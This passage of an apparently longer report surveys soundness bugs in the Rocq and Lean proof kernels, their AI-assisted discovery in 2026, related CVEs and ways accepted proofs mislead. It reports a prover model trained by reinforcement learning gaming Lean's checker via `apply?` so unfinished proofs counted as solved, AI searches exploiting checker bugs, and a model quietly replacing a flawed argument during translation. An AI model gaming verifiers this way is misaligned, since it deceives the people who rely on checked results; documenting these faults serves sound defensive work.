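Four separate bugs in the file trace back to a commit of 23 May 2006, which let certain inductive types adapt their universe level to their parameters. Developers fixed one in 2011, one in 2014 and two in 2019. The guard check also failed repeatedly, with five entries in the file. The release notes of Rocq (2025) for version 9.1 list another repair, of "incorrect guard checking leading to inconsistencies". Several people have extended the check since the 1990s, and for most of that time the code was its only exact specification, so there was nothing independent to compare the code with.

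The developers judged an accidental proof of False unlikely, or rated the risk as low, for 14 of the 49 bugs. They gave no estimate for another 14. The other 21 range from bugs that need a deliberately damaged file to ones that an ordinary user of some feature could trigger. The developers used the words "systematic" and "critical" several times.

### Lean, Metamath and other systems

Rocq's list of soundness bugs is the most detailed of any system in this report, so the shorter records of other systems may partly reflect less documentation. Kunčar and Popescu describe the proofs of False in early versions of PVS as folklore. They also mention Dafny, a language for verified programs, whose first design for combining ordinary recursion with recursion over infinite data was inconsistent.

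Unlike Lean 3's kernel, Lean 4's has had soundness bugs. The rewrite for Lean 4 also made the old external checkers unusable, which removed a safeguard just as the kernel gained new features. In the introduction to *Lean4Lean* that Broekhoff reproduces, Carneiro concludes that nobody should expect to outdo an earlier system by willpower. Carneiro adds that test suites are poor at catching soundness bugs, because these tend to occur where the developer did not think of the error and so wrote no test.

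A Metamath verifier has no evaluator, guard check or inductive types, so most of the faults above cannot occur in it. It can still get a substitution wrong or fail to enforce the condition that two variables must be distinct, which serves a similar purpose to the proviso on HOL's ABS rule. Definitions enter a Metamath library in the same form as axioms, so the basic verifier does not protect against a bad definition.

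### Has a kernel bug ever spoilt a theorem?

Experts often point out that these bugs have done little damage. In an Isabelle mailing-list discussion that included Matthias Schmalz, Paulson wrote that he had never seen work spoilt by a soundness bug in a theorem prover, though he had seen many pieces spoilt by unrealistic models, wrong axioms or irrelevant properties. In 2016 he said that, as far as he knew, nobody had ever published a machine proof of a theorem that turned out to be false (quoted in Carneiro 2016, *Talk on Formal Verification*).

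There is good evidence for this. Many of the bugs need a combination of features that few people use. Most mistakes in a proof script produce an error message, so a wrong proof passes by accident only if its mistake happens to trigger the bug. When developers repair a kernel, users rerun their libraries on it, and a proof that relied on the bug would fail. The Archive of Formal Proofs went through such a test with Kunčar and Popescu's patch.

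But one of Paulson's two claims is harder to check than the other. Suppose a mathematician formalises a theorem that was proved on paper decades ago, and the prover accepts the proof of one lemma only because of a kernel bug. The theorem is still true, so nobody will find a counterexample, even though the formal proof is invalid. Most large formalisations have been of known theorems, so the absence of false ones is weaker evidence that the kernels are sound than it seems. Carneiro begins his reply to Paulson by observing that people usually demonstrate a bug in a prover by proving a contradiction. An invalid proof of a plausible lemma is much harder to notice, because it looks like any other accepted proof.

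Ordinary users sometimes ran into the bugs too. Enrico Tassi found one by running coqchk on the Mathematical Components library, a large collection of formalised algebra. Coq had not been saving certain universe constraints in its compiled files, and the developers judged that somebody could exploit this by mistake. In several other cases, a user came across a fault by chance and reported odd behaviour, which a developer then turned into a proof of False. These faults had stayed harmless because deriving a contradiction from them took expertise.

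Few people have had that expertise. Gaëtan Gilbert found or helped find ten of the 49 fixed bugs listed in Coq's file and wrote some of the repairs, and a few colleagues found many of the others. A bug can easily survive for ten years when only a handful of people can look for it and all of them have other work. Such a community also treats a proof of False more as a curiosity than as an emergency. During the argument over Isabelle's cyclic definitions, Makarius remarked that Coq's users routinely discussed real breakdowns of the logic without much excitement.

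The developers' risk estimates also assume that users are honest. They rate one open bug as no risk because exploiting it takes a specially crafted compiled file, and a fixed bug as low risk because only a malicious plugin would be likely to contain the necessary code. A third bug, still open, corrupts memory but should cause nothing worse than a crash "outside a deliberate attack". These estimates are reasonable for a mathematician who wants a correct proof, but not for a contractor who is paid when the checker accepts a proof, or for a search program that tries millions of proofs and keeps whatever the kernel accepts. By 2026 people were using AI models to look for such faults.

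## Soundness bugs found with AI in 2026

In March 2026 the computer scientist Tristan Stérin had Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 try to prove False in several proof assistants. The experiment used about 72 hours of compute, and Stérin gave the model expert hints. The model produced seven proofs of False in Rocq, two in nanoda (the independent checker for Lean written in Rust) and one in lean4lean, Carneiro's checker. It found none in Lean's official kernel.

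Seven proofs of False is a lot for Rocq, whose developers list 49 fixed critical bugs over roughly twenty years, or two to three a year. The comparison is rough, because the seven proofs may not come from seven separate bugs. Stérin also cautioned that the hints were unequal, so his counts don't show that Lean's kernel was sounder than Rocq's.

Proving False suits a machine search unusually well because the kernel checks the result. If the kernel accepts a proof of False that uses no axioms, there is a flaw, whereas somebody has to judge a model's argument that it has found a flaw in ordinary software. Failed attempts waste little effort, because the kernel rejects them. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, which is why people can trust a small kernel, and it also helps anyone searching for the kernel's faults.

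### The Lean bug of 22 July

Lean's developers released version 4.32.1 on 22 July to fix a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The bug concerned opaque constants, whose definitions the kernel checks once and then never unfolds.

An unfinished proof may contain free variables, which stand for assumptions that hold only in one part of the argument, like the x in "let x be a proof of A". A finished declaration must not contain any, because x has no meaning outside that part. Lean's kernel checked this for ordinary definitions and theorems but not for opaque constants. The effect resembles that of the faulty `and_intro` in the miniature kernel, which dropped an assumption and so turned a conditional result into an unconditional one.

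The developers did not consider the bug a new danger. According to Lean's notes, only a malicious metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it, and such a program already has more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. People who receive proofs from strangers should use comparator, which checks an exported proof separately from the code that built it and was not affected by this bug.

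### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

A more serious case appeared three days later, on 25 July, when Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the Collatz conjecture is false. The proof had no gaps. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's original designer, described what followed in a postmortem excerpted on Tildes. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short proof of False and reported it as issue 14576. The developers pushed a fix within an hour, Joachim Breitner reviewed it and suggested improvements, and version 4.32.2 came out the same day.

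The fault was in the kernel's treatment of nested inductive types, where the type under definition appears inside another type. It arose only when the outer type had a phantom parameter, meaning one that none of its constructors' fields mention. Phantom parameters are common and useful:

```
inductive Measured (Unit : Type) (α : Type)
  | mk (value : α) : Measured Unit α
```

A `Measured Metres Float` and a `Measured Feet Float` each contain just one number. `Unit` is only a label, which lets the type checker reject programs that pass feet to a function expecting metres.

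Suppose a user defines a new type `Log`, and one of its constructors takes a list of `Measured Metres Log`. To check the definition, the kernel generates an auxiliary copy of `Measured` with `Log` in place of α:

1. In the original, the constructor's field has type α. In the copy, it has type `Log`.
2. No field in the original mentions `Unit`, so `Metres` appears nowhere in the copy.
3. The kernel checked the copy and found nothing wrong with it. It never checked the expression that the user had written for `Unit`.

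This does no harm with `Metres` in that position, but somebody could have put an ill-typed expression there, such as 3 added to a function. The rest of the kernel relies on every expression in an accepted declaration having a proper type, and a proof of False can exploit one that doesn't. The repaired kernel also checks the arguments for phantom parameters.

Ordinary Lean source could not trigger the bug, because the front end, which translates what users type, checks those arguments itself. Triggering it took a metaprogram that sent the definition straight to the kernel. De Moura classed it as an implementation bug, not a flaw in Lean's theory. Unlike the bug of 22 July, however, it also affected people who used comparator, because the definition was still bad after export.

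### How the same proof passed two checkers

Kumar's proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote separately from the official kernel. Nanoda did check the arguments of phantom parameters, but the old version had an unrelated fault. When a proof extracted a field from a record, nanoda didn't verify the name that the proof gave for the record type. Kumar's proof used an expression that only the old nanoda would accept, and put it in a place that the official kernel didn't check.

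Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda fault, and Bailey's checker had been fixed, about a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Breitner suggested that several people found such bugs at about the same time because models strong enough to find them had recently become available.

Lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel, a missing check, because Carneiro had ported its handling of inductive types from the official code.

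The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) advises anyone who has to guard against malicious proofs to upgrade nanoda as well as Lean. De Moura concluded that checking with an independent kernel still works, since the false proof needed two distinct bugs. That is correct for honest mistakes, which are very unlikely to trigger a different bug in each of two kernels. It is less reassuring against a search program, which can test each candidate proof on both kernels and keep only those that pass both, so the bugs don't have to coincide by chance. Upgrading fixes the two known bugs, but a search program could exploit another pair in the same way.

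### The fixes of August

Version 4.33.0 followed on 10 August with twelve changes to the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) classifies them as soundness bugs, possible soundness bugs or general hardening, and notes for half of them whether they affect comparator. Version 4.33.1, dated 21 August, fixed three more soundness bugs, which are listed in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026). The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), from September, describes the same three because that release was the next in the main series. The table lists each fix under the first stable release that contained it.

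| First release | Fault | Affects exported proofs? | AI model named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1, 22 July | Opaque constants could contain free variables | No | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| 4.32.2, 28 July | Arguments of phantom parameters went unchecked | Yes | AI assistance, model not named |
| 4.33.0, 10 August | Other gaps in the check against free variables (a possible soundness bug) | No | No |
| 4.33.0 | A fault in the module system | No | No |
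| 4.33.0 | Some universe levels that may turn out to be the level of propositions went unrecognised | Yes | No |
| 4.33.0 | User-chosen names could clash with the kernel's internal names for nested types | No | No |
| 4.33.1, 21 August | The equality cache assumed transitivity | Yes, by inference | OpenAI internal models |
| 4.33.1 | A test for propositions gave the wrong answer when a computation got stuck | Yes, by inference | OpenAI internal models |
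| 4.33.1 | An overflowing reference count corrupted memory | Probably | OpenAI internal models |

The notes don't use the comparator label for the last three bugs, but they describe these bugs as important to people who check proofs from untrusted sources. The developers also report how nanoda, which receives only exported proofs, responded to exploits for the first two.

The universe-level bug was a gap in simple bookkeeping. A formula such as imax(u, v) can equal 0, the level of propositions. Lean applies stricter rules to propositions than to data, so a kernel that overlooks this possibility may apply the wrong rules.

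Apart from the possible one, the table lists eight soundness bugs fixed in about a month. The release notes link four of them to AI, and de Moura's postmortem links a fifth, the phantom-parameter bug. The notes list no finder for the other three. Their fixes are numbered slightly higher than the fix for issue 14576, so these bugs probably came out of the review that followed it.

### A cache that changed the kernel's answers

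Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported the three bugs of 21 August, which were found with the company's internal models. The first was in the code that records which expressions the kernel has already found to be definitionally equal.

Because Lean's algorithm for definitional equality misses some true equalities, its answers need not be transitive. The cache, however, stored equal expressions in groups, so the following could happen:

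1. The kernel asks whether a equals c. The algorithm fails to confirm it, and the answer is no.
2. The kernel asks whether a equals b, and then whether b equals c. Both answers are yes, and the cache puts a, b and c in one group.
3. The kernel asks again whether a equals c. The cache finds them in the same group, and the answer is now yes.

The last answer is mathematically right, since real definitional equality is transitive, but the change in the answer caused the problem. The kernel generates a recursor for each inductive type, with computation rules that must match the recursor's type. OpenAI's input made the kernel produce a recursor whose type disagreed with its computation rule. For the natural numbers, that would be like an induction principle whose type gives the proof of P(n + 1) a proof of P(n) to use, but whose computation rule doesn't supply it. An OpenAI agent then built two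 different exploits from this bug.

The developers replaced the groups with a plain list of questions and answers, so the same question now always gets the same answer. Nanoda and Breitner's new tool, lean-inductive-models, rejected both exploits.

This bug would have been hard to find by reading the code for false statements, because every equality the cache returned was true. A reader would have had to notice that another part of the kernel relied on getting the same answer twice.

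### The fault that nanoda shared

The second of Selsam's bugs also got past nanoda. Proof irrelevance makes any two proofs of the same proposition equal, so if data could be extracted from proofs, one proof carrying 0 and another carrying 1 would yield 0 = 1. The kernel therefore checks whether an expression is a proposition before it allows a field to be extracted.

To decide whether an expression was a proposition, the kernel computed the expression's type and checked whether the result was Prop, the type of all propositions. Sometimes the computation got stuck before it reached any universe. The kernel should then have rejected the expression as malformed, but instead treated it as "not a proposition" and skipped the restriction on extracting data.

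The developers then found a second copy of the faulty test in the code for inductive types. The first repair had missed it because it was an old version written out in full, although according to a comment beside it, the code should have used the shared test.

Nanoda had the same bug, which is evidence against the idea that separately written checkers fail independently. Bailey's checker follows the same logic as the official one, so both have to handle the case where this computation gets stuck. Two programmers can easily overlook the same case, even when they work in different languages. The developers believe that lean4lean does not have this bug, although it had copied the phantom-parameter one.

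### A counter that overflowed

The third bug was beneath the kernel, in the runtime that manages Lean's memory. The runtime counts the references to each object and frees the object when the count reaches zero. The counter has 32 bits, so enough references make it wrap around. The runtime can then free an object that the kernel is still using, and something else may take its place in memory. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could use this to prove False.

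No rule in the kernel's code was wrong, and reading that code would not have revealed the problem. The fix, a method from the programming language Koka, freezes the counter at its limit so that the object stays in memory. Checkers that don't use Lean's runtime, such as nanoda, were safe, but lean4lean may not have been, because it is itself written in Lean.

The August release also addressed a related weakness in GMP, the arithmetic library the kernel uses for large numbers. Versions before 6.3.0 have bugs that can make Lean's results wrong in rare cases, and Lean's portable Linux releases had shipped with version 6.1.2. Lean now requires 6.3.0. By default, it also does not compute numerals larger than 128 megabytes, which keeps the arithmetic within a well-tested range.

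Other changes added checks that were not needed to stop any known exploit. The most interesting one covers recursors, which the kernel used to generate and install without checking, on the assumption that its generator was correct. The kernel now checks the type of each recursor and confirms that each computation rule returns a result of the expected type. This separates proposer from checker inside the kernel, with the generator as proposer. The new check would have stopped the mismatched recursor that came from the equality cache, whatever had caused the mismatch.

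### Rocq's vulnerabilities

In August the security company VulnCheck began to assign CVE numbers to these faults. CVE is the public register of software vulnerabilities, and system administrators follow it to decide what to update. Five of the entries concern Rocq:

| Fault | Affected versions | Finder |
|---|---|---|
| Guard check ignores calls between functions defined together | 8.20 until 9.2.0 | Tristan Stérin |
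| Guard check loses track of a recursive function passed as an argument | All before 9.2.0 | Tristan Stérin |
| Guard check trusts altered information after a change of type | Up to 9.2.0 | Yann Leray |
| Universe check stays off after a module closes | Up to 9.2.0 | Gaëtan Gilbert |
| The report of a theorem's assumptions leaves out an unsafe definition | Up to 9.2.0 | Jason Gross |

The two entries that name Stérin are probably among his seven from March, so adding them to that total could count them twice. Every entry also credits Jonathan Brossard of the company MOABI. VulnCheck's entries for Lean name him too, so he may have prepared the advisories rather than found the bugs.

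Three of the five faults are in the guard check, which had already failed repeatedly before 2026. VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover 8.20 before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Non-Terminating Fixpoint* explains the first. When several functions call one another, the check must determine which of their parameters stay the same from call to call, but it examined only calls that a function made to itself. If no function in the group called itself directly, the check treated every parameter as unchanging, even one that grew each time one function called another. Rocq then accepted an endless recursion as terminating.

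In the next case, a recursive function passes itself to another function, which calls it on something that isn't a smaller piece of the original argument. If the other function has an ordinary definition, the check unfolds it and finds the call. According to VulnCheck, the check did not follow the call when the other function was itself recursive. This fault allowed a type definitionally equal to its own negation, which is essentially the type `Bad` that the positivity check is meant to forbid.

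Leray's bug resembles the one that Dénès and others found in 2013, when the guard check assumed that changing an expression's type could not change its size. VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover through 9.2.0 Guard Checker Trusts Corrupted Recursive Tree After Transport* describes how the check accepts an argument after a rewrite from one type to an equal one, even though the rewrite changes the stored information about which pieces count as smaller and nothing rechecks it. The demonstration relies on two axioms that follow from univalence, the principle in homotopy type theory that equivalent types are equal, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-72704*. These axioms are consistent with Rocq's logic, so the contradiction comes from the guard check. A fix existed in August, but the developers had not yet merged it.

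Gilbert's bug is in how Rocq restores a setting, not in its logic. Rocq lets users turn off the universe check inside a module, and the setting should lapse when the module ends. Rocq did restore its main setting, but the part of the kernel that compares universe levels had its own copy, which stayed off. Rocq therefore reported the check as on while the kernel still accepted the kind of circular universe that leads to Girard's paradox. VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover through 9.2.0 Universe Checking State Desynchronised After Module Close* adds that the list of a theorem's assumptions also showed nothing unusual, and that no fix was available.

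A fix seems to have arrived in the autumn. The Fedora Linux ticket *CVE-2026-72714 rocq* (Vasilev, 2026), closed on 6 October, lists Rocq 9.3.0 as the fixed version. This is limited evidence, because Vasilev's (2026) parallel ticket for the bug with functions passed as arguments also lists 9.3.0, while VulnCheck puts that repair in 9.2.0. The field evidently records the version Fedora shipped, not the first release with the repair.

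Gross's bug is in Rocq's command for listing a theorem's assumptions, not in the kernel. VulnCheck reports that the command left out definitions made with the universe check turned off when the theorem depended on them through certain module features. People who use the command to enforce a ban on unchecked definitions would have missed these.

VulnCheck rates each of the five at 6.8 out of 10, or medium, and NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, had not added its own score to the entry on calls between functions. The Lean bug behind the Collatz proof also received 6.8 in Lutra Security's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026). The scoring method rates how an attacker gets into a computer and what damage follows. It cannot account for the fact that a single accepted proof of False makes every other verdict of the program worthless, or for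 whether a bug needs an unusual combination of features. For people who maintain proofs, the useful part of these entries is the list of affected versions.

### A proof of Fermat's Last Theorem from a string function

In September the security company Trail of Bits published a short Lean "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that relies on a soundness bug. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports that the company's researchers came across the bug while using GPT-5.6 to try out a new method of code review. The bug affects all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1.

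The bug is in a low-level function that cuts a piece out of a string. For extremely large positions, the function's logical definition gave an empty string, while its compiled version returned the whole original. Anyone who used both versions in one proof could show that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and from that prove anything, including Fermat's theorem. Rocq's virtual machine had failed in a similar way, when it treated constructors that are distinct in the logic as the same.

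Trail of Bits stresses that this is not a soundness bug in the kernel. The proof uses `native_decide`, a tactic that runs compiled code and adds the result as an axiom. Lean's command for listing axioms shows this axiom, so a reader who runs it can see that the theorem depends on the compiler. Lean's developers fixed the memory fault within about three hours of the report and the remaining disagreement between the two versions five days later.

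The paper contrasts its few lines with a formal proof of the same theorem that Anthropic had announced, which is 13 million lines of Lean. Nobody will read a proof that long in full, so people who rely on it depend heavily on the kernel and the tools around it.

### Why so many appeared at once

Part of the answer is that the kernels contained more bugs than people had realised. Lutra Security lists every Lean version before 4.32.2 as affected by the phantom-parameter bug, and VulnCheck lists every Rocq version before 9.2.0 as affected by the bug involving functions passed as arguments. The phantom-parameter bug was therefore already in Lean's kernel when Stérin's search found nothing there in March. A search that finds nothing is evidence that a kernel is sound only if it was likely to find an existing bug, and Stérin's evidently wasn't.

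The other part is that searching for bugs now takes less work. Before 2026, a handful of experts found most of Rocq's critical bugs in time left over from other work. Between March and September, Stérin, Hulin, Kumar, Selsam and the researchers at Trail of Bits all found faults with the help of models, in some cases only days apart. Routine testing has also grown in scale. A post on the blog kirancodes.me describes how Claude spent one night attacking a compression library that its programmers had proved correct in Lean. The author first removed the theorems and documentation so that the model wouldn't give up on code it knew to be verified. Claude ran 16 test programs in parallel, wrote 48 exploit files by hand and made more than 105 million test runs.

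Expertise still matters, though. Stérin's model received expert hints, and VulnCheck's entries for the bugs of Leray, Gilbert and Gross don't mention AI. Some of the increase may also reflect more attention, since a false disproof of a famous conjecture will lead people to read kernel code. Nobody has tried to separate these causes by, for example, running the same models on the same kernels with and without expert guidance.

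Overlap between separate searches can help estimate how many bugs remain, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. If separate searches kept finding the same bugs, few would probably be left. Hulin, Kumar and Selsam each found different bugs in Lean's official kernel, which suggests that there were many. But the method works poorly here because developers fix a bug as soon as somebody reports it, so later searchers can't find it again. The one apparent overlap is the fault in nanoda that both Chen and Kumar's model found, and even that may not count if the model had seen Chen's report.

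On an optimistic reading, the system is working. Developers fixed the phantom-parameter bug within an hour of the report, nanoda caught two of OpenAI's exploits, and the kernel now has checks that would stop whole classes of bugs. The three bugs Selsam reported can be triggered only by deliberately constructed input, so the developers see no risk for a project that processes only its own source code. The September release listed no kernel soundness bugs beyond those from August.

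It is too early to conclude that the supply of soundness bugs has run out, though the idea has some merit. On 10 August Lean released a version with twelve kernel changes, several of them purely for hardening. Eleven days later it released fixes for three more ways to prove False, one of which nanoda had also accepted. The quiet that followed had lasted only about three weeks by the September release. Later models may also find bugs that earlier ones missed, as happened in Lean between March and August.

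There is no evidence so far that anyone has used these bugs to deceive. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-72711* (2026), an entry on the bug that Hulin found, reported no known exploitation as of 21 November, although demonstration code was public. It recommends upgrading to 4.32.2, but Lean's own notes place the fix one release earlier. The entry's evidence comes partly from sensors that record attack traffic, and a bad proof produces no such traffic. A deceptive proof would be in a file that a checker had already accepted, and would be discovered only if someone rechecked the file with a repaired kernel.

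## Accepted proofs that mislead without a kernel bug

Rechecking a file with a repaired kernel finds the proofs that relied on a bug, but it doesn't help when the kernel was right and people misunderstood what it had checked. A kernel certifies only that one exact formula follows from the axioms in use. That formula may not mean what its author intended, and the screen may display a different one. The axioms may already include the conclusion, and sometimes the theorem never reaches the kernel.

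### Statements that miss the problem

Researchers test AI provers on collections of problems translated into Lean, and they tend to treat the scores as beyond doubt because a kernel checked every proof. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, audited five such collections in 13 versions, about 10,000 problems in all. Their programs raised 4,833 warnings and, for about 400 of them, produced a machine-checked certificate of the fault, such as a counterexample to the statement. The counts include repeats of defects that appear in several versions.

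One faulty statement came from CombiBench, a collection of combinatorics problems. It concerned the smallest period N of a sequence W, and the translator wrote this as "no N′ smaller than N is a period of W". That sounds right, but it contradicts itself:

1. Put 0 for N′. The assumption then states that 0 is not a period of W.
2. Shifting a sequence by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so under Lean's definition 0 is a period of every sequence.
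3. The assumptions contradict each other, so any conclusion follows from them.

A prover can "solve" this problem in a line or two without doing any combinatorics, and the kernel is right to accept the proof.

Other statements are ambiguous before anyone translates them. Problem 741 in the list of questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős asks about the "density" of certain sets of numbers, and "density" has several technical meanings. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that an AI agent proved part of the problem under one reading and disproved it under another, and that a third reading is still open. Each reading gives a legitimate theorem or question, and only a person can decide which one Erdős meant.

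Reviewers of formal statements make mistakes too. Ammanamanchi and colleagues criticise the Lean version of an algebra exercise about a linear map T on a space V because it omits the assumption that V has finite dimension, which they consider necessary. The exercise asks for a subspace U that T maps onto the whole range of T and that shares only the zero vector with the null space of T. Such a U exists in any dimension by the axiom of choice, which is available in Lean, so the Lean version is true and slightly more general than the textbook's.

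### Printed one way, proved another

Even a careful reader can only judge the formula on the screen, which may differ in meaning from the statement the kernel proved. Freek Wiedijk called a proof assistant Pollack-inconsistent, after Randy Pollack, if it can print a theorem in a form that means something else when read back in.

Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, a forum thread, gives an example in two lines. With the names changed, it looks like this:

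```
local instance swapped : Add Nat := ⟨Nat.mul⟩
theorem strange : 1 + 0 = 0 := by rfl
```

The first line makes `+` stand for multiplication from here on. The second states that 1 times 0 is 0, which is true, and the kernel accepts it. But Lean prints the theorem as `1 + 0 = 0`. Anyone who copies that formula into a fresh file gets a false statement about addition.

Rute points out that the file compiles, the list of axioms looks clean, and Lean's commands for displaying a theorem show the misleading version. The file also passes lean4checker, the developers' tool for replaying a compiled file through the kernel. None of these tools has made an error, because each deals only with whether the proof is valid. The trick is obvious in a two-line file, but in a project of a million lines, the first line could be in a file that nobody opens.

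A reader can have Lean print the whole expression, including the parts it normally hides, and `swapped` then appears where the standard addition should be. This works for a short theorem, but the full expression for a statement in advanced mathematics may run to many pages.

### The Navier–Stokes statement

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of a fluid:

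∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f,  ∇·u = 0

Here u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity and f is an external force. The official description offers four statements, and proving any one of them counts as a solution. Two of them are about fluids in unbounded space:

- **A:** With no force (f = 0), every smooth starting flow that dies away at large distances stays smooth for ever.
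- **C:** There are a smooth starting flow and a smooth force f for which no smooth solution with finite energy lasts for ever.

B and D are the corresponding statements for flows that repeat periodically in space. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), its system proved C and D. The fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force makes its speed grow without bound in finite time. About 10,000 AI agents found the argument in roughly 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check a Lean version.

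The dispute is about the force. Statements A and C could both be true, since a fluid might always stay smooth when left alone and still break down under a particular force. OpenAI's theorem therefore meets the wording of the official problem but doesn't settle whether an undisturbed fluid can break down, the question many mathematicians wanted answered. Scientific American described the force as an often-ignored part of the problem. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* argued that a company sure of its claim would collect the prize, and took OpenAI's decision not to as a sign of doubt. This inference is a guess, because OpenAI's announcement gives no reason for the decision. Quanta Magazine described the result as resolving a Millennium Prize Problem and wrote that the Lean check had given mathematicians confidence in it.

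Lean cannot settle this dispute, because both sides can agree that the formal theorem is correct. In the Superinteressante interview *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, Leonardo de Moura said that members of the Lean community had run the proof, which is hundreds of thousands of lines long, through checkers they had built, and that it passed. That is good evidence against a kernel bug, but it has no bearing on whether a theorem with a force answers the question.

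People had already got the Lean statement of the Navier–Stokes problem wrong. In March 2025 Morrison (2025) objected to a public repository that claimed to state the Millennium problems in Lean. Its Navier–Stokes statement was that a single case, with its initial conditions, either has a smooth solution or breaks down. If "breaks down" just means "has no smooth solution", that is true of every case by elementary logic. Vergo and Skrivan (2026) discussed a proof claimed in January 2026 that relied on the same repository. Skrivan still thought the repository's statement was wrong.

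#### Does the paper match the Lean proof?

A second argument concerns OpenAI's written paper. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares it with the Lean code and finds that the two prove some steps differently. In one lemma, OpenAI's paper bounds the first m derivatives of a solution using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorems are weaker because they need m + 5. OpenAI's paper sums a series whose terms shrink like the inverse third power of the frequency, while the Lean proof uses the inverse fourth power, which requires an extra derivative. Elsewhere, the Lean proof takes a different route to a bound on a pressure term, so its bound involves a quantity that doesn't appear in the paper's version.

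None of this casts doubt on the theorem. The weaker lemma was evidently enough, since the kernel accepted the final result, and Bastounis and colleagues make no claim about whether the paper is right. They object to treating the Lean code as proof that the paper's argument works. A small example shows how the two can separate. Let p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, and suppose a student "proves" that p(x) ≥ 0 for x ≥ −1 like this:

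1. The roots are −1, twice, and 1, once, so p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)².
2. Both factors are non-negative when x ≥ −1, so p(x) ≥ 0.

Both steps are wrong. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), and x − 1 is negative for x below 1. When the researchers asked GPT-6 Astra to translate this argument into Lean, it quietly found the right factorisation and returned a valid proof. An AI model that revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts it has an incentive to repair or replace a bad argument, and nothing in the process checks that the Lean proof follows the original reasoning.

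Bastounis and colleagues also prove that faithful translation is, in general, harder than the halting problem. We can infer little from such worst-case results about an ordinary paper, which people can translate with effort. Their comparison of the two proofs is more useful.

After a meeting at the Royal Society on 29 October, the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reported that Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution. It also reported that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

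On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a 79-page paper claiming that a fluid can break down with no force at all. This would settle the question that OpenAI's theorem left open, and it would also imply statement C, because f = 0 counts as a smooth force. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster* reported in late November that nobody outside the team had yet confirmed that the Lean statement matches the real problem, and that the team had not yet released a numerical certificate that the proof depends on. Official recognition of any solution is years away because the Clay Institute, according to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*, requires publication in an approved outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and broad acceptance by mathematicians.

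### Axioms and placeholders

A statement can be exactly right and its proof still worthless. Lean users write `sorry` where they have not yet found a proof, and Lean fills the gap with an axiom called `sorryAx`, which proves anything. Lean normally prints a warning. The command `#print axioms` also reveals it:

```
theorem wrong : 1 = 2 := by sorry
#print axioms wrong
-- 'wrong' depends on axioms: [sorryAx]
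```

Most mathematics in Lean depends on at most three axioms: `propext` (propositional extensionality), `Classical.choice` (the axiom of choice) and `Quot.sound`, which makes related objects equal when a user groups them into classes. Any other axiom needs an explanation. It may be legitimate, since some authors deliberately assume a published theorem that nobody has formalised, or the file may declare `axiom h : P` and "prove" P by citing h. Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn that a test is worthless if the problem file, or any file it imports, lets a prover do this.

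`#print axioms` outputs a list of names, so it doesn't show whether an axiom is reasonable or whether the theorem statement is the right one. It is also an ordinary command outside the kernel. In Rute's thread, Thomas Zhu described a fault in Lean 4.19.0 that made the command skip certain constants, so it could miss axioms. Participants disagreed about whether the command belonged to the trusted computing base.

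### DeepSeek-Prover-V2

In 2025 DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a pair of language models that write Lean proofs. DeepSeek trained them by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many proofs and receives a reward when Lean accepts one. The smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, learned a trick that made Lean appear to accept unfinished proofs.

The trick used `apply?`, a tactic that searches the library for a lemma that fits the current goal. It works as an assistant to a person, who is supposed to pick one of its suggestions and type it in. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, the following could happen:

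1. `apply?` fails to finish the goal and leaves a hidden placeholder, like `sorry`.
2. The proof also contains a mismatch between universe levels.
3. Because of the way the two interact, the usual warning about `sorry` does not appear, and Lean never produces a theorem that has passed the kernel's ordinary checks.
4. The file compiles without an error, and the test program counts the problem as solved.

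A search for "sorry" in the file also finds nothing, since the model never wrote it. The kernel worked correctly, and the fault was in the interface around it.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues found the trick in at least three of DeepSeek's claimed proofs. One was for miniF2F, a set of 488 competition problems, and two were for PutnamBench, a harder set based on an American university competition. Lean users were discussing the case on their forum by 7 May 2025. Rute wrote there that the proof looked rather empty and used `apply?`, so a suspicious reader had something to notice. He worried that the next such bug might involve a powerful tactic whose proofs always look short, in which case nobody could tell a trick from good automation by reading the proof.

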